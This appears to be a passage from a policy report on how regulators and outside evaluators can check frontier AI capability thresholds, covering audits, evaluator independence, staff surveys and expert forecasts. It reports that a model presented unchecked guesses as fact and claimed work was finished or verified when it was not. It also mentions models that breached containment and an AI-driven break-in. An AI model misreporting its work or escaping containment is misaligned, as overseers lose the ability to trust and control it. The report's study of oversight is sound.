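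The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Supervision had been very cooperative until then, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the regulator. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes that they were less simple than the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

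By requesting information, the Office gets the developer's account of its tests. To check a disputed score, the Office would have to use its power to evaluate the model. Article 92 allows this if the information the Office has gathered is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The article doesn't explicitly permit training a model, so the Office would probably have to argue that training counts as a technical means of access.

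Illinois will rely on yearly outside audits, which start in 2028. In the hacking example, an auditor could establish that the company ran the test its framework describes and followed its own rule for acting on the score. If the framework calls for a test without tools, the score of 41 complies. Each audit also covers the past year, during which a developer may have released several models.

IFP notes that neither California's law nor New York's requires any disclosure specific to automated research. By its reading, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. Evaluators invited by AI companies are therefore the main source of outside information about automated research in the United States.

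Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The two-page accord calls for internal controls on models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems.

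The accord creates no legal requirement. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, a phrase also used in the summary of its terms in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). An auditor could satisfy the accord by finding that a company's monitoring works, without deciding whether any model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord, so a narrow six-week pilot may count as part of an audit. The December 31 deadline for hiring auditors pressures developers to find someone quickly but does not determine how much that person may see.

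In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) proposes that Congress go further and pass a law with five elements, including audits and embedded evaluators. The law would benefit Anthropic commercially by putting its rivals under the obligation it has already accepted. It would also fix the main weakness of the present arrangement, which is that Anthropic can end it at will.

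### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator

Companies chose all the evaluators in the 2026 agreements. OpenAI also approves the Transluce employees who work on its premises, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The Gujarat trial, which used auditors the factories neither chose nor paid, cut false reports by about 80%. AI developers have so far given up only part of their control over choosing and paying evaluators.

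Direct payment is the smaller problem. OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace for the pilot, and Transluce and its staff take no money from the company. METR relies on donations, refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies and has never accepted funding from the companies themselves, though it uses large amounts of free computing from them. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators also shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

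Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its work resembles a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a regulator would hesitate to rely on an assessor that OpenAI had tried to buy. OpenAI's protocols partly address this with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

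The company controls an evaluator's access, which is worth more to the evaluator than a fee. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also helped design the kind of safety policy it now assesses.

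METR's published work is better than this criticism suggests. It found Anthropic's argument inadequate in May, disputed the company's position on a threshold in November, and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. But none of those findings stopped a product launch, so they were easy for Anthropic to tolerate. No one knows how it would respond to an evaluator whose ruling cost it months of sales.

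Gyges is right about authority. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator, and a bank can't dismiss them for an unwelcome report. A law could come closer to this by having a public agency appoint the evaluators and requiring the agency's consent before a company removes them. Companies could still have the right to object to evaluators with a clear conflict of interest or a poor security record.

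The review process can also make it hard to separate the evaluator's work from the company's. For METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the two organisations exchanged drafts, and each revised its own document several times. That probably made both documents more accurate. But readers could see how much the company had changed its report only because METR described the process in an appendix, and a less careful evaluator might leave this out.

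### Staff, computing and budgets

Few people can do this work. METR's website names 27 technical staff below its leadership, so the six at Anthropic would be more than a fifth of them. If five leading developers each wanted a team of six, they would need 30 people. Money seems less scarce, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it takes time to hire evaluators and for them to learn a particular company's systems.

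Regulators draw on the same small group of evaluators as the companies. METR has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing loss of control, and the UK's AI Security Institute helps fund METR. If METR's methods have a blind spot, it will affect both its evaluations for companies and its advice to regulators. A regulator should therefore have some tests designed by its own staff, even if outsiders do most of the work.

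For the United States, IFP has recommended that CAISI have 184 staff and $84 million a year, or about $457,000 per employee, including computing and other costs. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, proposed $50–100 million. IFP calls these figures a minimum and says managing a response to automated research would take substantially more. It also proposes letting CAISI place staff inside companies, organise outside evaluators and report directly to a senior official.

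Computing costs would not use up such a budget quickly. Five long runs on each of 100 hacking tasks cost about $5,000 at the prices AISI paid, so CAISI could run that test on 50 models for about $250,000. Building realistic tasks that the models haven't seen costs more, because it takes skilled people whom the developers also want to hire. Laboratory trials with novices are also expensive and slow.

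Evaluators also need secure places to work. OpenAI supplies Transluce with on-site equipment, which lowers the risk of a leak but leaves Transluce dependent on machines that OpenAI controls. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It says that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename (METR, 2026). Attackers still stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, though it gave access only to public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An agency holding evidence from every leading developer would be a more attractive target.

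### The developers' case for limits

Anthropic described its redactions from METR's November report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would want to protect such information for commercial reasons, but there is also a safety argument for withholding it. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing the method would spread the capability its threshold is meant to control.

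IFP thinks companies overstate the danger of disclosure. It argues that the leading American and Chinese developers already understand most of the general technical measures, and that the public has an extraordinary interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research. It makes an exception for particular breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Under that approach, Anthropic could withhold its methods and still publish its estimate of the acceleration, including the doubts that appeared only in the private version.

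A developer could show the regulator all the evidence, publish a redacted version and let the evaluator confirm that the redactions didn't change the conclusion. METR and Transluce already have the right to tell readers if redactions significantly affected their conclusions, but the American agreements don't provide for an official who sees the full version and can act on it.

Security is a stronger reason to limit access to model weights than to limit access to documents or test results. Each extra person who can copy the weights gives a thief another way to steal them, and a stolen model has no safeguards. Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by working on the company's machines, where they can prompt, probe and train a model without taking a copy. The company can log their work, provided it does not use the logs to prepare for their tests.

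Companies also want time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors include such a delay. This is sensible if an evaluator has found a way around a safeguard, because criminals could use the method. It is much harder to justify if the evaluator has found that a model crossed a threshold, because the company could release the model before the report comes out. A regulator could allow a short, fixed delay for security flaws and require evaluators to tell it immediately when a model crosses a threshold.

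Thorough assessments can delay releases. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, METR's work on automated research took eleven and Apollo's will take four months, all longer than the 30 days in the federal scheme. If a developer releases a new model every two months and each must wait for an eleven-week assessment, the backlog will keep growing. This is a good reason to keep evaluators in the company year-round, so that they already know its systems when a new model arrives and can concentrate on what has changed.

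Evaluators also vary in quality, and a poor one can raise a false alarm as easily as miss a threshold crossing. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in talks to evaluate Anthropic's models. Common standards for evaluators are at an early stage. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other assessments. A developer that doubts an evaluator's competence could ask for a second team to repeat the test on the same saved copy of the model, with the same access.

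## Surveys, forecasts and the use of expert judgement

After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR still could not say whether the company had crossed its threshold for automated research. Better access reduces such doubts but seldom removes them, so someone has to judge what the evidence shows.

### Where judgement enters

Anthropic's policy has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for help with new kinds. People had to choose those dangers and decide how much help from a model would count, and no experiment can settle either choice.

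In June 2026, Anthropic also had to judge mixed evidence. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model, general biologists who used the model in an exercise on plant disease did better overall than teams with specialists in that field. Expert graders estimated that two days of the teams' work was equivalent to 40 to 95 working days. But reviewers rarely found the model's approaches new, and it sometimes carried out plans in which it had noticed flaws. Anthropic could not test before launch whether the biological designs would work. It concluded that the model was near but below the CB-2 threshold, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

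Anthropic also had to decide how much doubt to accept. For CB-1, it assumed that the model had crossed the threshold unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, while for CB-2 it in effect assumed that the model had not. OpenAI had split the burden of proof in much the same way for GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's choice mattered less because Fable 5, the public version, came with filters that block high-risk biology work anyway.

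### What experts want from a threshold

The largest survey on these questions is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the OECD and GovAI. In autumn 2024, the team invited 379 people to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 70% of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Academia, government, business and civil society each made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of respondents, and nearly a third of respondents lived in the United States.

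| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system has crossed | 1.28 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
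| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The worry that companies may play down risks applies to thresholds based on the estimated probability and severity of harm. A developer that makes its own estimates can stay below such a threshold by being optimistic, without manipulating any test. Schuett and colleagues note that it might do so unintentionally. The rating of 1.44 shows how widely experts share the worry, but it isn't evidence that any company has played down risks.

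Respondents from business differed from the others on several points. Their average score was 0.50 for the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when it crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They were also less concerned about the limits of current tests (0.67 against 1.46). They may know the tests better, or they may have been thinking of the burden that distrusting the tests would place on business.

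The survey gives a regulator more help with procedure than with numbers. Respondents agreed that it is unclear which protections would be adequate for a given level of ability (1.13), and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. They disagreed most about compute thresholds. The questionnaire did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have nudged respondents towards supporting them.

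### How well experts foresee crossings

A regulator could use accurate expert predictions of when models will cross a threshold to have its tests ready in time, but the best-known check on such predictions is discouraging. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about AI and epidemics, and asked them when models would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030. The researchers then ran a study to establish the human standard and found that models had already reached it.

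The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late. Models had also far outscored individual virologists, who are an easier standard than a team. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the experts' average on questions in their own specialities. A regulator that had scheduled its first biology tests by the median forecast would have run them years after models crossed the threshold, and an ordinary safety margin would not have closed the gap.

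The same specialists put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, including the one on the virology test. Over ten years, those figures amount to about 3% and 14%. A condition they had set for the higher risk had already been met when they answered. They thought that safeguards on models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, would lower the yearly risk to 0.4%. Nobody can check these risk estimates the way the researchers checked the date.

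Ignorance of biology does not explain the error, since 78% of the specialists had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They may have known less about how fast AI models were improving. The error is a single missed date, so it doesn't show that experts are always late.

A newer study suggests an error in the other direction. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test how access to language models affects people's skill in a biology laboratory, and forecasters predicted the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of the forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results, presumably because the models had helped less than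 they expected. Experts thus seem to have expected models to do well on a written test too late, and to help people in a laboratory somewhat too early. That adds to the case for using cheap triggers early and expensive ones later.

Superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, also predicted the trial more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did. An agency that consults only specialists in the risk may therefore get worse predictions than one that includes people with a good forecasting record. The forecasters also agreed in advance that they would expect about twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from models. A regulator could ask for such judgements before a trial, when nobody yet knows which developer the result will hurt.

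### Asking the developer's own staff

For automated AI research, the developer's own employees have the most relevant knowledge because they use the model every day, often before anyone outside has seen it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 already included a section on an internal survey of model use. Such surveys grew more important as models passed most of the company's automated research tests, since those tests could then no longer rule out the capability.

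| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools? | At first, 11 chose "unlikely" (below 50%) and 5 did not; after follow-up, 15 said below 50% and 1 gave no direct answer |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 18 staff | Can it replace an entry-level researcher or engineer now, or after three months of work on its tools? | 1 said it already could; 4 saw a 50% chance within three months |
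| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 staff | How much does the model increase your output? | Median estimate of four times |

The Opus 4.6 survey was the main basis for Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the questionnaire favoured that answer. The questionnaire's opening line told staff that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

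The range of answers offered was a bigger problem. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, so a researcher who put the chance at 1% would have given the same reply as one who put it at 45%. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, a regulator following the decision rule for acting under doubt would want safeguards at any probability above 5%. The regulator could not tell from sixteen replies of "unlikely" whether the staff put the chance above or below 5%. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

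Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. It reported that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and that others became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It apparently did not question the eleven who gave reassuring answers, although some of them might have misread the question too. As a result, the follow-up could only reduce the number of answers implying a higher risk. The follow-up also shows that staff were not answering anonymously. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure.

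Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but METR found that one of the five had never answered directly and that the company had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating research.

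For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the first survey answers without following up, though it suspected that a conversation with respondents would have lowered their answers. It also relied less on the survey than before. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold mainly from its experience of using the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer after talking to employees and watching research. It conceded that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make legible to outsiders, and it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

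The productivity survey shows how much can depend on how the answers are interpreted. Because progress also depends on computing power, Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain had an overall effect below the threshold of two, and thought that individual productivity would have to rise roughly another tenfold to reach it. The fourfold figure may itself be too high. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company thinks so, and cites METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI raises their productivity. Staff also credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions in its first weeks, but on inspection the contributions, though real, were smaller than staff had described or different.

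Mythos 5's system card, published two months later, reports no new survey on replacing researchers. It again relies on daily use, along with unpublished measures of acceleration and a review of 886 uses of the model. In 41 of these, the model presented an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. An outsider can assess these examples more easily than an officer's impression. They would be more useful alongside a count of the same mistakes by human researchers.

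By August the judgement had become harder to make. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction.

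Staff have an obvious conflict of interest, since a finding that the model has crossed the threshold could delay a product their employer wants to sell. But not all the known errors favour the employer. People who enjoy a new tool overrate it, which would cause false alarms, and five of 16 employees first gave the less convenient answer even though the form invited the other one. The weak points in this record are the wording, the one-sided follow-up and the summary, all of which management controlled. A regulator would do better to keep surveying the staff but have an outsider run the survey, who could write the questions, collect the answers anonymously as percentages and publish their distribution. Sixteen or 18 people would still be too few, because if a tenth of a company's researchers believed that the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them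 about 19% of the time.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who serve for two years. The Commission appointed all 60 on June 1, 2026, two months before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Most work in academia, according to the Commission.

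The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. It can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the law's conditions for systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The second ground could cover efficient models that stay below the compute threshold. An alert must give reasons and needs the votes of a majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. After receiving a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, request protective measures or close the alert without acting.

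"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which suits a step that will probably lead first to an investigation. The rules on evidence are less suitable. To request a developer's documents, the member leading the task must get the support of a third of the panel and persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only that member and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see what the developer sends. Thirty-one people might therefore have to vote for an alert based on test results that only three of them had read.

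Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Because the ban covers only a member's own ties, a person whose employer depends on a developer for access to its models could apparently still serve after declaring it, although the Commission is supposed to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks.

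There is no public sign of an alert so far. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, by late November the panel had contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, and was still working out the scope of its first projects. If the panel sends an alert, the AI Office will have to do the testing or hire someone to do it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave the size of the evaluation unit in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter complaining that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as compute use and test results.

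### Making judgement accountable

Several methods could make these judgements easier to trust. Few of them have faced a real test in AI.

| Method | Error it guards against | Evidence from AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate written estimates before discussion | People copy a senior colleague or the first speaker | Forecasts converged after sharing; no test of whether that made them more accurate |
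| Recorded reasons | The conclusion goes further than the evidence | METR's review found such errors; no controlled test |
| Disclosed interests | Readers trust a judge who has a hidden stake | The EU panel requires it; no test of its effect |
| Scoring against outcomes | Confident people get more weight than accurate ones | Superforecasters beat specialists in predicting one laboratory trial |
| A stated default when experts disagree | Deadlock, or whichever answer is convenient | Companies have applied one; nobody has compared alternatives |

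In the Delphi method, long used in other fields, experts give separate, anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In the study of the laboratory trial, forecasts of biological risk drew much closer together after the participants saw both one another's forecasts and the trial's results, so it isn't clear which had the effect. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the respondents who expected the virology crossing after 2030 could have agreed perfectly and still been wrong by five years.

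Recorded reasons have at least proved useful. METR could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic had kept and shared the questionnaire. It could do much less with a judgement an officer had formed from conversations. Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest way to handle it and probably the weakest, because it tells readers about the conflict without removing it. The Gujarat trial cut false reports by changing who chose and paid the auditors.

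Scoring has the best evidence, though it comes from one trial. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability an expert gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that a developer's next model will solve at least 50 of the 100 hacking tasks, and another gives 60%. If the model solves 55, the first expert scores 0.81 and the second 0.16. If it solves 45, they score 0.01 and 0.36. One question is too few to judge an expert by, but a regulator could ask dozens each year about tests that were due anyway and give more weight to the experts who did well. Anthropic's three-month question would have suited this if staff had been able to give percentages. Catastrophes are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored this way, so the regulator would have to assume that people who predict test results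 well also judge danger well.

The default can decide the outcome even when everyone answers honestly. If replacing an entry-level researcher had been the legal threshold, a majority vote of the 18 employees who assessed Mythos Preview would have found that the model had not crossed it, because most of them thought it would probably fall short. But one thought it could already do the job, and four gave it a 50% chance within three months. Even if the other 13 put the chance at zero, the average would be about 17%, which would trigger a rule requiring safeguards above 5%. The EU panel's majority rule makes inaction the default, while Anthropic's original policy made safeguards the default whenever the company could not rule out a crossing. A legislature should choose between these defaults before it knows whose model will be assessed.
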